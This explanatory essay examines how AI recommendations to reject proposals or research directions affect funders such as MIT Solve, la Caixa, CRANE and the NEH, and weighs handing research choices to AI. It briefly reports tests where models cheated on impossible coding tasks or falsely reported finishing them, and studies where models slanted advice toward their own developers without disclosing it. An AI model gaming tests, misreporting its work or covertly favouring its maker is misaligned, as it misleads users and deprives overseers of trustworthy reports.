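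The correlation between people's errors and models' errors would be especially useful to know. Suppose the errors of five committee members have an average correlation of 0.4, which makes the five worth 1.9 independent judges. The committee then adds five equally accurate models whose errors also have an average correlation of 0.4 with one another. If the correlation between a person's errors and a model's is also 0.4, the group of ten is worth only 2.2 independent judges, but if it is 0.1, the group is worth 3.2. Models could therefore add a lot to a human committee even if they were no more independent of one another than its members are.

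That test would settle the question only for forecasts, which can be scored against results. No result could show whether Amsterdam should have looked for fraud or for people missing out on benefits. For a question like that, the range of interests among the judges may matter more than the correlation between their errors. The city's consultants approved Smart Check, but the council of benefit recipients and advocates opposed it. A team facing that kind of choice would probably learn more from the people its project would affect than from another model.

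## What happens when people and institutions act on an AI's rejection

An AI's advice against a bad project has no effect unless somebody acts on it, and wrong advice can do a lot of damage if people trust the AI enough to stop checking. Some of the best evidence comes from research funders and competition organisers, who turn down hundreds of proposals a year. Some now use AI to help choose which ones to reject.

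### An experiment with real proposals

MIT Solve, part of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly competitions for technology projects that address social problems. Its staff usually reject about half of the applications in a first screening. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested how AI recommendations change that decision. They drew 48 proposals at random from the 531 in a 2024 health competition and had 228 people make 3,002 decisions to pass or fail them. Seventy-two of the screeners were MIT Solve staff, judges and affiliates, and the other 156 were students or recent graduates.

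The screeners applied MIT Solve's usual five questions, and a proposal had to pass all of them:

1. Is the application complete, appropriate and intelligible?
2. Does at least a prototype exist?
3. Does the project address the competition's question?
4. Does it depend on technology?
5. Is it good enough that an outside reviewer should take the time to read and score it?

MIT Solve's staff considered the second, third and fourth questions objective and the first and fifth subjective. The fifth comes closest to judging the project itself, although a proposal can be worth a reviewer's time even if the project should not be built.

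OpenAI's GPT-4 answered each question separately, guided by examples from the previous year's screening. It wrote a rationale of about 200 words and gave a percentage chance that the proposal met the criterion. The researchers chose to count anything below 75% as a failure because the organisers wanted to drop more than half of the applications. With that cut-off, GPT-4 recommended passing 20 proposals and rejecting 28. Lane and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off was somewhat arbitrary and that the percentages were not true probabilities.

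Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI verdict, the verdict alone, or the verdict with GPT-4's reasons. They had about two and a half minutes per proposal. They could open an AI-written summary under all three conditions, so even the comparison group, which saw no verdicts, had some AI help.

| | No AI verdict | Verdict alone | Verdict with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals that screeners passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |
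| Agreement when the AI recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement when the AI recommended rejection | 38% | about 60% | 65% |
| Agreement with rejections on objective grounds | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Agreement with rejections on subjective grounds | 24% | 44% | 56% |

In the first column, "agreement" means screeners reached the same decision as GPT-4 without seeing it. The last two rows are calculated from the study's regression results.

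The AI's verdict alone had a large effect. Adding reasons made no significant difference when the AI recommended passing a proposal or rejected it on objective grounds, but when it rejected one on subjective grounds, reasons raised agreement by about another 12 percentage points. Screeners passed these proposals about three quarters of the time without the AI's verdict, but rejected them slightly more than half the time when they saw the verdict and its reasons.

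The agreement rates in the table imply that about 60% of the AI's rejections were these disputed ones, made on subjective grounds. The written reasons therefore had the most influence on the kind of judgement where GPT-4 and unaided people disagreed most.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later account of the experiment, reports an overall increase in agreement of 19%. This probably means percentage points, since the earlier version reported agreement of 54% without the AI's verdict, 73% with the verdict, and 75% with both the verdict and reasons.

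### Whether the screeners decided better

Following the AI more often is an improvement if the AI is usually right. MIT Solve also wanted some extra rejections, because the screeners who worked without the AI's verdicts had been too lenient for its needs. To measure quality, Lane and colleagues compared the screeners' choices with outside judges' ratings.

The published accounts of that comparison do not fully agree. In the 2024 version, screeners who saw only the verdict chose better proposals than either of the other groups. In the 2025 version, both groups that saw AI verdicts did better than the group that did not, and adding reasons brought no further improvement. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes the newest version, which found that the verdict alone improved decisions but the verdict with reasons did not. All three versions support giving screeners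 the verdict, and none found that adding reasons helped. It is less clear whether screeners who saw the reasons did better than those with no AI verdict.

According to Wright, the newest analysis also found that reasons led screeners to reject substantially more proposals that the expert panel would have advanced. These rejections are false stops by the panel's standard, but the panel was only giving an opinion.

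The evidence about unconventional proposals is weaker. The 2025 version reports that explanations "may increase rejection of high-potential unconventional solutions" and calls this evidence concerning. The word "may" is appropriate because the sample of 48 proposals probably contained only a few that were both unusual and promising. The effect is still plausible, because GPT-4 had learned the standard from examples of earlier decisions, and an unusual project is harder to compare with those.

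Lane and colleagues think that screeners relied on the explanation instead of checking the proposal. In the 2025 version, they link greater agreement to how persuasive the text was and whether it was consistent across the five questions. A consistent explanation can still be wrong. GPT-4 also produced both its reasons and its score by generating likely text, so the reasons were not a reliable record of what caused the verdict.

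Records of mouse clicks offer some support for this explanation. When the AI gave reasons for rejecting a proposal on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more in the application were more likely to overrule it. But the screeners chose how much to click, and some may have clicked more because they already disagreed with the AI and were searching the proposal for support.

The AI's rejections influenced the experts, who were MIT Solve's own staff and judges, about as much as they influenced the students. Léonard Boussioux, one of the researchers, said in Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver’s Seat?* that experts examined the AI's suggestions more critically but usually agreed with them in the end.

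These results complicate the advice to ask a model for the fact behind each objection, which works only if somebody then checks the fact. "No prototype exists" is easy to check against the application, and giving reasons for objective rejections like that one did not increase the AI's influence. "The quality is too low" is much harder to check, and there the AI's reasons changed many decisions. Several screeners suggested that people should form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. This would take longer, but if people wrote down their first opinion, a team could at least see how often the AI had changed somebody's mind.

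A board deciding whether to fund a large project would spend more than two and a half minutes on it, and might rely less on the AI. GPT-4 is also an old model. Newer models probably make better recommendations, but they also write more convincing explanations for their bad ones, so the problem may not have shrunk.

### When the AI rejects proposals by itself

After the experiment, MIT Solve used an AI tool in its real competitions. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* explains that the tool estimated each proposal's chance of advancing and sorted proposals into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review". A staff member had to decide only the "To Review" proposals. In the experiment, GPT-4 had to pass or fail every proposal, whereas the new tool could leave uncertain cases to people.

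MIT Solve later audited 80 of the proposals that the tool had passed or failed, and its reviewers agreed with 70 of the decisions. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed a proposal that people would have failed. It had rejected the other two proposals. On a second look, the reviewers agreed with one of those rejections. They still thought the other was wrong, but they did not think that proposal would have reached the semifinals.

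This is a good result, but the rate of wrongful rejections is still unknown because the published figures do not divide the 80 into passes and failures. One mistake among 40 rejections would be 2.5%, while one among ten would be 10%. MIT Solve reasonably considers a wrongful pass the safer error, since people will review the proposal again in the next round. A wrongly rejected applicant gets no second review unless somebody runs an audit.

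The AI's reasons were less reliable than its verdicts. The reviewers thought at least one of the AI's selected reasons was wrong for 53% of the proposals that both they and the AI had rejected. They judged 63% of its longer written explanations clear and accurate enough to send to applicants. MIT Solve decided it was not ready to use them for feedback.

A correct rejection with a wrong reason may be acceptable in a competition that only needs a shortlist. A company deciding whether to build a product has more to lose from a wrong reason. If an AI correctly advises against the product but blames the technology when the real problem is that nobody wants the product, the company may spend another year improving the technology.

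People also rejected most of the uncertain "To Review" proposals, from 59% in one competition category to 73% in another. Only 3% of these proposals reached the semifinals, and under 1% became finalists or winners. MIT Solve is therefore considering letting the tool reject more of them automatically. For every 1,000 such proposals, that would spare people up to 1,000 decisions but lose about 30 semifinalists and fewer than ten finalists or winners.

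MIT Solve can estimate that loss only because people reviewed these proposals. If the tool starts rejecting them automatically, the organisation will stop learning how many would have succeeded. It could keep the estimate up to date by still sending a random share of the proposals to staff for review.

### Removing weak proposals before peer review

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large charity in Barcelona, uses AI at a similar stage for much larger grants. Its health programme offers research groups in Spain and Portugal up to €1 million over three years. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024), in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*, report that the programme receives 500 to 700 applications a year and had recently funded 6.7% of them. About 200 expert reviewers score the proposals from 1 to 8, and roughly 80 applicants then go to interviews.

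The foundation wanted to spare those experts from reviewing immature proposals. Three AI models each select the 30% of proposals they rate most likely to score in the bottom group, and the system flags a proposal only if all three select it. Two people then check the flagged proposals, and the foundation rejects one only if both agree that it is weak. All other proposals go to full review as usual. One reason for the human check is that EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing.

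Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, a summary of a Nature article, gives the figures for the 2025 round:

| Stage | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Received | 714 |
| Flagged by the AI | 122 |
| Rescued by the human reviewers | 46 |
| Rejected | 76 |
| Sent to expert peer review | 638 |
| Funded | 34 |

Requiring all three models to agree may be less cautious than it sounds. If each had picked 30% of the proposals independently, all three would have agreed on about 19 of the 714 (2.7%). Assuming the 2025 round used the same rule, they agreed on 122. Part of that agreement must come from proposals that really were weak. But the models had also learned from the same foundation's past decisions, so they may share mistakes, as the models in the previous section did.

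The human check mattered at La Caixa, where reviewers overruled the AI on 38% of the 76 proposals it had flagged. They upheld its recommendation for the other 62%, which is close to the share of AI rejections that MIT Solve's screeners accepted when they could see the verdict. Without seeing a verdict, those screeners had agreed with only 38% of the AI's rejections. La Caixa has no such comparison group. Its reviewers knew the AI had flagged every proposal they read, so the figures do not show how many they would have rejected without that warning.

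A rough calculation gives a sense of what the screening could have cost. Of the 638 proposals that went to peer review, the foundation funded 34:

34 / 638 = 5.3%

76 × 5.3% ≈ 4

If the 76 rejected proposals had been as good as the rest, about four of them would have won a grant. The real number is probably lower, and could be zero, since the AI and two people all judged them weak. The foundation cannot find out the number from its own process, because none of the 76 reached the experts who might have supported them.

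Even if the foundation missed four winners, it would spend its fixed budget on other proposals instead. The loss is the difference in value between the projects it missed and the ones it funded, which could be small if many good proposals narrowly miss out every year.

The savings were also modest. The foundation avoided full reviews for 76 proposals, or 11% of the total, which saved 228 expert reviews at three per proposal. But two people had to check each of 122 proposals, for a total of 244 checks. The screening saves effort only if a check is much quicker than a review, which it probably is.

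Bouzón-Arnáiz, of the foundation, says that the proposals it removes this way had "no chance" of winning a grant in the end. The figures don't justify that much confidence. The claim is also about what the foundation would select, which depends on its past preferences. The models learned to recognise proposals that resemble those rejected earlier, and they can do this very well without being able to assess whether the research is worth doing.

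Carbonell Cortés and colleagues note that an algorithm that closely matches past reviewers may be repeating the reviewers' biases, for instance against applicants whose English is less fluent. The foundation's judgements are also not very stable. In its 2020 round, proposals moved an average of 3.79 places in rankings of about 12 between the expert scores and the interviews.

An "immature" proposal can also address an important question. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, imagine a researcher who wants to study how AI news systems serve speakers of a small language. There is no dataset or accepted measure of success, so a rival project on a widely used English system looks more feasible. If funders keep choosing the readier project, the lack of earlier research will keep the small language poorly studied. Trattner and LaRosa propose small preparation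 grants for such proposals. A screening tool could direct promising but unready proposals to those grants, provided that someone has separately judged the question important.

La Caixa's use of AI is still unusual. *Funding by Algorithm*, a 2025 handbook for research funders, has five case studies, and only la Caixa's is about scoring proposals before review. The others cover tasks such as matching proposals with reviewers and assessing the effects of already-funded research.

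### How many proposals to reject

In June 2026, CRANE, a network of British cybersecurity researchers, invited applications for a share of about £580,000. Its call, *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems*, offered up to £50,000 per project and welcomed "speculative and adventurous proposals". The web page described a panel that would meet in September to prioritise the applications, but no AI screening.

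Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half of the applications before any person saw them. Ten days later, the magazine's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE would redo the whole review after a backlash from academics. Because the rejections took effect without human review, the correction depended on applicants finding out and complaining.

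If CRANE publishes how many AI-rejected projects it funds after the second review, other funders will know how many the AI wrongly rejected, at least by the panel's standard. That count will be fair only if the panel doesn't know which proposals the AI rejected.

Rejecting half of all proposals is much riskier than rejecting the weakest tenth, even with the same AI. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) provides figures for estimating the difference. It compares six open models' scores for 2,267 recent applications to two British research councils with the scores of the original reviewers and panels. The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores and 0.17 with the panels' scores.

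Suppose that the AI's scores and the reviewers' follow bell curves with a rank correlation of 0.26, and consider the tenth of proposals that the reviewers liked best. The share of these that the funder would lose depends on how many proposals it lets the AI reject:

- If the AI rejects the lowest-scoring tenth, the funder loses about 3.5% of the reviewers' favourites.
- If the AI rejects the lower half, the funder loses about 31% of them.

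Rejecting 10% or 50% of applications at random would lose the same share of the proposals that reviewers most wanted to support, so the AI helps in both cases. But a funder that lets this model reject half of its applications would still lose nearly a third of those proposals. If the panels' scores are used instead, where the correlation with the model is 0.17, the funder would lose about 38% of the panels' favourites.

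CRANE's tool may have been considerably better than Gemma 3 27B, which is neither new nor especially strong. Human reviewers also disagree a lot. In Yusuf's study, the correlation between two individual reviewers averaged 0.24, only slightly above the 0.19 between the model and an individual reviewer. Rejecting half of the proposals on one person's opinion would therefore be nearly as wasteful. Panel members agreed with one another much more (0.38) than with the model (0.14), perhaps partly because they had seen the same reviews.

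Yusuf suggests that AI scores could help funders find the weakest proposals for quick rejection, or replace one human reviewer. The calculation supports using the scores to reject a small share of proposals, as la Caixa does, but not a large share, particularly when the funder has asked for adventurous ideas that reviewers and models may both find hard to score.

CRANE's money comes from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, which had announced its own plans for AI earlier the same month. UKRI intends to explore AI-assisted assessment, starting with a trial on past applications. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) describes this as one of eight measures to speed up decisions, and says that UKRI has promised to maintain "the centrality of human judgement". CRANE's experience shows that it matters when people use that judgement,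 because a panel that sees only the surviving half makes every final award but has no say over the other half.

### When people ask a different question

The National Endowment for the Humanities, a US federal agency that funds research and cultural projects, ended roughly 1,400 grants in 2025. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had given ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked whether each related to diversity, equity and inclusion.

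Whether a grant relates to diversity is a separate question from whether it deserved funding. ChatGPT could correctly answer that a history of school segregation in one American city relates to diversity, whether the research was excellent or worthless. That answer is a reason to end the grant only if someone has already decided that the government should not fund work on that topic. People made that decision, and a more accurate model would only have applied it more consistently.

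Officials decided which grants to end, and the 1,400 that the agency terminated are a different set from those ChatGPT flagged. Counting every terminated grant as an AI error would blame the model for decisions that people made. Omitting ChatGPT, however, would hide how little information some of those decisions rested on, since a short description can mention a topic without explaining what a project has found or how close it is to completion.

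The agency was abandoning projects it had already approved and partly paid for. An adviser on whether to continue would have needed to know how much money remained and what the government would lose by stopping halfway, which a topic label does not include.

Even if officials had asked ChatGPT whether each project was worth the money, the model would have needed a standard for what counts as worthwhile, and they could have written their preferred one into the prompt. A yes-or-no answer from an AI can make that policy choice look like a finding, so anyone reviewing the decision should read the prompt as well as the answers.

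### Finding the wrongful rejections

In all these cases, people chose the standard the AI applied, but the choice is much easier to see in some than in others. MIT Solve wrote down five questions. La Caixa's standard lies in thousands of past scores and decisions, so applicants cannot read it and the foundation may not be able to state it fully.

| Case | Where the standard came from | Who could overrule the AI | What could reveal a wrongful rejection |
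|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Solve experiment | Five written questions and a chosen cut-off | The person screening | Ratings by outside judges |
| MIT Solve's later tool | The organisation's screening criteria | Staff, for uncertain cases | An audit of the AI's decisions |
| La Caixa | The foundation's past decisions | Two human reviewers | A full review of some rejected proposals |
| NEH terminations | A topic that officials chose | The officials themselves | Complaints and lawsuits by grant holders |

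People who can overrule an AI do not always have a reason to do so. At la Caixa, the two reviewers were supposed to look for mistakes. At the NEH, the officials who could have overruled ChatGPT were carrying out the policy that had led to the question it was asked. The NEH grant holders had already been spending the money and knew what they had lost, and scholarly organisations went to court on their behalf. But an applicant whose proposal fails an early screening often cannot tell whether the AI made a mistake or the competition was strong.

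Funders can look for mistakes in several ways without waiting for complaints. La Caixa could start with the 46 proposals that its reviewers rescued, since these went on to full peer review. At the average success rate, two or three of them would have won a grant. If none did, that would be only weak evidence that the AI was right to flag them, because even if they were as good as all the others, there would be about an 8% chance that none would win.

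The rescued proposals are probably the best of those the AI flagged, so the foundation would also need to look at the ones it rejected. It could send a random 20 of them to full review each year. One year would reveal little, because even if the rejected proposals were as good as the rest, none of the 20 would win a grant about one time in three. After three years, with 60 proposals, that chance would fall to about 4%. The experts' 1-to-8 scores would be useful sooner, because every reviewed proposal gets a score and very few get a grant.

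A funder can also check for good proposals that were rejected without doing extra reviews. For example, a screening tool might reject every proposal scoring below 40 and send the rest to peer review. Proposals scoring 39 and 41 are probably very similar, so if reviewers often like those just above the line, the tool is probably rejecting good ones just below it. This method reveals little about proposals far below the line.

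Trattner and LaRosa describe a 2018 study by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt that compared early-career researchers in the Netherlands who had narrowly won a grant with those who had narrowly missed one. The two groups had nearly identical review scores. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much further funding, partly because those who had missed out were less likely to apply again. The study did not find that research made possible by the first grant explained the advantage. A funder that wrongly rejects a proposal can therefore lose later proposals too.

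Having an AI judge old applications with known outcomes, called a back-test, is a safer first step than screening live ones because it puts no current applicant at risk. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes how one university funder is learning to use AI in its decisions. The funder receives more than 70 letters of interest a year and shortlists about 15, and its back-test covered more than 200 past applications. UKRI plans a similar trial on past applications.

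The overall rate of agreement with past decisions can be very misleading. If a funder shortlists 15 of 70 applications, an AI that rejects all 70 agrees with the funder 79% of the time and loses every project the funder wanted. The funder should ask what share of the shortlisted applications the AI would have rejected. Even then, it would learn only whether the AI repeats the funder's choices. If its reviewers wrongly rejected an excellent idea five years ago, an AI that rejects it again is scored as correct. To correct for that, the funder would have to find out what became of the applicants it turned down, some of whom will have carried out the same project with other funding.

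## Leaving the choice of research directions and technologies to AI

A funder that screens proposals with AI still decides the purpose of its programme. It could also hand over that decision by asking an AI system which lines of research to fund and which to drop. Some existing plans for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, would give AI a growing share of the research and eventually a say in what to study, because AI may advance faster than human researchers can study it.

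The argument against leaving these choices to AI starts with a claim by John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, that a client who cannot tell good work from bad cannot reliably buy good work. Spending more does not solve the problem, because the client may still hire whoever is most convincing. The second premise is that people are poor judges of which research directions are worth pursuing. If both premises hold, a funder has no dependable way to find out whether an AI adviser is choosing well.

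### Research that is hard to evaluate

Some research is much easier for a buyer to judge than the rest. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research into three kinds by how people can evaluate it. The last column of the table applies this scheme to decisions about research directions.

| Kind of work | How people evaluate it | Example of a question about a direction |
|---|---|---|
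| "Number go up" | One clear measurement | Will this method make a model better at predicting text? |
| Normal science | Experiments, data and mathematics | Does the effect that this programme relies on exist? |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Is this the right problem to work on? |

Carlsmith's examples of conceptual research include philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where disagreements often persist. The category depends on how people can check the work. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because experiments and mathematics could test it. Some conceptual questions, such as how a technology will affect society, will eventually have a factual answer, but too late to help people decide whether to build it.

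Alignment strategies and priorities are largely conceptual. A funder can sometimes make a question easier by paying for a small pilot, which may show whether a method works at all but cannot show that the problem is worth solving.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, reaches a similar conclusion. It describes some work as "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is assessing whether a research direction is worth pursuing. As evidence, the paper cites the history of science, in which whole fields have rejected well-supported ideas or put huge effort into unproductive ones. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and gave up the idea only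 after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905.

Physics recovered because people kept testing ideas, and advice to stop can prevent such testing. Michelson and Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the aether. An adviser could have correctly predicted that they would find nothing and recommended dropping the experiment. If they had followed that advice, physicists would have lost some of their best evidence against the aether.

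Training can also make an adviser's mistakes harder to spot. If developers reward a model for research that human reviewers approve of, the mistakes that survive will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing an impossible task in 29% of samples. Testers could catch this because they knew the tasks were impossible, but nobody has comparable knowledge of whether a field of research is a dead end.

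### When an adviser finds nothing wrong

A critic of Carlsmith's essay argued that a researcher can usually check an AI system's claim that a research plan is missing an important idea, but cannot check its claim that nothing is missing without considering everything the system might have overlooked.

An AI adviser's lack of objections to a research direction is some evidence that the direction is sound, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the adviser finds real flaws. Suppose that 20% of proposed directions have a fatal flaw, and that the adviser wrongly objects to 10% of the sound ones. If it catches 66% of the fatal flaws, a direction that draws no objection has about a 9% chance of having one. If it catches only 30%, the chance is about 16%, not much below the original 20%. To measure the catch rate, a funder needs a set of directions with known flaws, and experts may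 not agree on which directions are flawed.

This asymmetry favours advice to stop when the adviser gives a specific objection, such as that a necessary dataset does not exist. But an adviser can also recommend stopping because a research direction has nothing useful to offer. That is as hard to check as the claim that nothing is missing, because somebody would have to rule out every valuable result the research might produce. This is a particular problem for basic research, since even its supporters often cannot predict its results.

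### Replies to the argument

People routinely delegate to experts whose work they cannot fully check. Most computer owners don't understand the engineering inside their machines, and they are right to leave it to engineers, but they can see whether the computer works. Someone who follows an expert's advice not to build something gets no such feedback.

Research funders already accept that limitation when they rely on human experts. AI should therefore be compared with the people who would otherwise decide, and the argument about buyers does not show that those people are better. One advantage of the current system is that a researcher rejected by one panel can try another with different tastes. If every funder uses the same model, or models with the same assumptions, that second chance may disappear.

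Supporters of AI strategy advice also reply that strategic judgement is partly testable. Prediction markets can score a model's forecasts, and models have become good at programming even though automatic tests measure only part of what makes code good. Human strategists' judgement is also hard to verify, and many prominent strategists would probably refuse a test. A funder might reasonably prefer a model with a good record on partial tests to a respected person with no record.

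These tests are less informative about advice to stop. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an article about AI tools that help people work out what is true, suggests training models only on material from before a certain date, so that researchers can test them on later events. A researcher could ask such a model which lines of work to abandon, then look at what happened to them. But the test can show that advice to stop was wrong only if somebody carried on with the work. It would miss any directions that everyone abandoned, which might include the model's worst mistakes.

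A third possibility is to develop a better standard of success. Forethought considers forecasting a fairly easy case and conceptual research the most worrying one, because people may reward an explanation for being satisfying even if it clarifies nothing. Its suggestions include collecting examples of wise decisions and recording researchers' internal discussions for later use in training. A model trained on such records could learn how good researchers decide to drop an idea. It would also learn the researchers' habits, and a record of why a team dropped an idea does not show whether the team was right.

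Carlsmith is more optimistic, partly because AI could first automate the research that people can test. Automated researchers could run many experiments on methods of evaluation, such as checking whether AI assistance helps people reach the right verdict on questions with known answers. People could then use the best methods on conceptual questions, but they would have to assume that the methods work there too. Bowkis and colleagues consider predicting whether they will an open problem.

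Carlsmith also aims for work as good as that of the best human experts, which is a lower standard than truth. Philosophers often agree on which work is excellent even when they disagree about the answer. Meeting this standard may be enough for a funder that wants good arguments on both sides, but not for one that wants a verdict, because excellent cases for ending a programme and for continuing it can both meet it.

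A funder could limit the damage from bad advice by reducing funding for a doubtful direction instead of ending it. If a small group keeps working, its results can still show that the adviser was wrong. This costs money, but much less than funding every direction in full.

### Technologies that may be dangerous to create

Keeping a small group going is a poor precaution if the technology itself is the danger, because a small group may be enough to create it. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a strategy for such cases called differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against dangerous technologies. For example, a government might fund vaccines and disease sensors while trying to slow the development of biological weapons. Bostrom doubted that anyone could permanently prevent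 a technology with large commercial potential, so he focused on the order in which technologies arrive. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks this reasoning is too quick to dismiss bans, since an imperfect ban can still be useful, just as a lock is useful even if it won't stop a determined burglar.

An adviser applying this strategy has to decide which technologies are dangerous, and Nielsen shows how hard that is. A shield against nuclear missiles, which seems protective, could make a country more willing to strike first because it would have less to fear from retaliation. Bostrom's 2002 paper classed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as worth promoting, partly because it could advise on policy and reduce other risks. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call it protective, although he thinks it may turn out to be essential.

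Nielsen recommends that several independent evaluators assess each technology and regularly revisit the assessment. An AI adviser could be one of them, and would be especially useful for finding ways a protective technology could become a weapon, because people can examine each scenario it describes. Its assurance that a technology is safe would be much less useful. If evaluators wrongly approve a self-spreading weapon, they may have no opportunity to learn from the mistake, whereas a company that wrongly approves an ordinary product loses money and learns something.

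Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) tentatively applies the same strategy to AI itself, favouring improvements in AI's ability to understand and predict the world ahead of its ability to build new technology. One obstacle is that it is easier to tell whether a developer has produced a powerful technology than whether somebody has correctly forecast that releasing it would cause an irreversible catastrophe, so ordinary training methods may improve AI's ability to build technology faster than its ability to predict the consequences.

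### Advisers that rivals could share

One developer's decision to stop may achieve little if its competitors continue. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, suggests that AI advisers could help rivals stop together. The main concern is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems and progress accelerates beyond people's control. Goldhaber argues that people could coordinate to avoid one if they trusted their advisers, the advisers used reliable methods of finding the truth, and those methods had enough in common for rivals to trust one another's conclusions.

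In one of Goldhaber's scenarios, everyone has such an adviser and most people conclude that the race is dangerous. They also realise that others agree, which makes it easier to demand a halt. In another, governments use advisers to understand what their rivals might do and to design ways to check that everyone keeps an agreement.

Goldhaber's proposal is meant to avoid an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, but Goldhaber refuses to build a recommendation against one into the AI advisers. They should recommend against it only if the danger is real, and Goldhaber allows that they might not support halting superintelligence at all. If designers decide the conclusion in advance, or "write the answer at the bottom of the page", rivals lose their reason to trust the advice. Likewise, a company's managers learn nothing new from an internal AI adviser's objection if they know its developers trained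 it to oppose that kind of project.

Shared advice might still not be enough, because rivals can agree about a risk and take it anyway. Suppose two rivals each decide whether to build a powerful AI system. If only one builds, it gains 20 and the other loses 20. If both build, neither gains an advantage. Each side would lose 100 in a catastrophe, which is equally likely whether one side builds or both do. The table shows one side's expected result.

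| Chance of catastrophe | Own choice | If the rival stops | If the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Stop | 0 | −30 |
| 10% | Build | +10 | −10 |
| 30% | Stop | 0 | −50 |
| 30% | Build | −10 | −30 |

At a 10% risk, each side does better by building, whether or not the other does. So both build and get −10, although each would have got 0 if both had stopped. Accurate advice does not change that incentive, so they would need an agreement with penalties. At a 30% risk, each side prefers to stop as long as the other does too. Shared advice could help a great deal by assuring each side that the other also sees the danger, but each would still want proof that the other had stopped.

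In this example, the change happens when the risk reaches 20%. If the true risk is 30% but a trusted adviser estimates it at 10%, the rivals may race when they could have agreed to stop. Goldhaber gives this kind of bias as one reason for scepticism, because the companies that build AI advisers have an incentive to play down catastrophic risks.

### Advisers whose makers have a stake

Researchers have found that some models favour the companies that made them. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years. The user mentioned considering an investment in an AI company, and the researchers varied which one. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google, its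 developer.

A model might reasonably have taken the question to be about that particular investment, so Betley and colleagues ran another test. The user shared a tweet sceptical of language models and asked how likely any company was to reach artificial general intelligence with them. The tweet tagged one AI company, which should not have affected the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still favoured Anthropic, and their reasoning mostly did not disclose the bias.

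An adviser can also be biased without giving a false number. In a third test, a user was choosing between an interesting job and a better-paid but duller one, and asked only for relevant research. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape a job to make it more meaningful, and citing it makes the duller job look better. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the duller job was at Anthropic, but in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic for it. Someone who read only one answer could not notice this difference. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models first, so the results may exaggerate how much worse Claude is than its competitors.

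*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) found a similar bias at more companies. Finke and Casper had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and other models scored how favourable each answer was. On their scale, 0 means a company's models treat its own controversies like anyone else's, and 1 is the greatest possible favouritism. The estimates were 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. Finke and Casper found no evidence of favouritism by models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

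In one of the most extreme answers, a DeepSeek model was asked whether an allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested OpenAI's data was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. It said no and mentioned lawsuits against OpenAI. Most answers were much less lopsided. At each of the four companies with a measurable bias, the newest model was the least biased, though newer models may be better at recognising when they are being tested.

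Neither study tested advice on whether to build an AI system. Researchers could do so by giving models the same proposal to halt a training run and changing only the company's name. A model with a company bias might recommend halting its own developer's project too rarely, or a rival's too often. But this test would miss a bias that all the models share. Every AI company benefits from continued AI development, so models from all of them might understate its risks whichever company the proposal names. To detect that, researchers would need to compare the advice with actual outcomes, or with the models' answers about similar risks in industries where AI companies have no stake.

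### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI companies' leaders argued publicly over how much decision-making people should ever give up to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The reasoning is that if AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, people would die because of a refusal to let it decide. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, objected to a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for people to keep agency over the future.

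Mills also listed earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In 2024 Amodei described a possible reversal of roles in research, in which AI systems would lead projects and give orders to people. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

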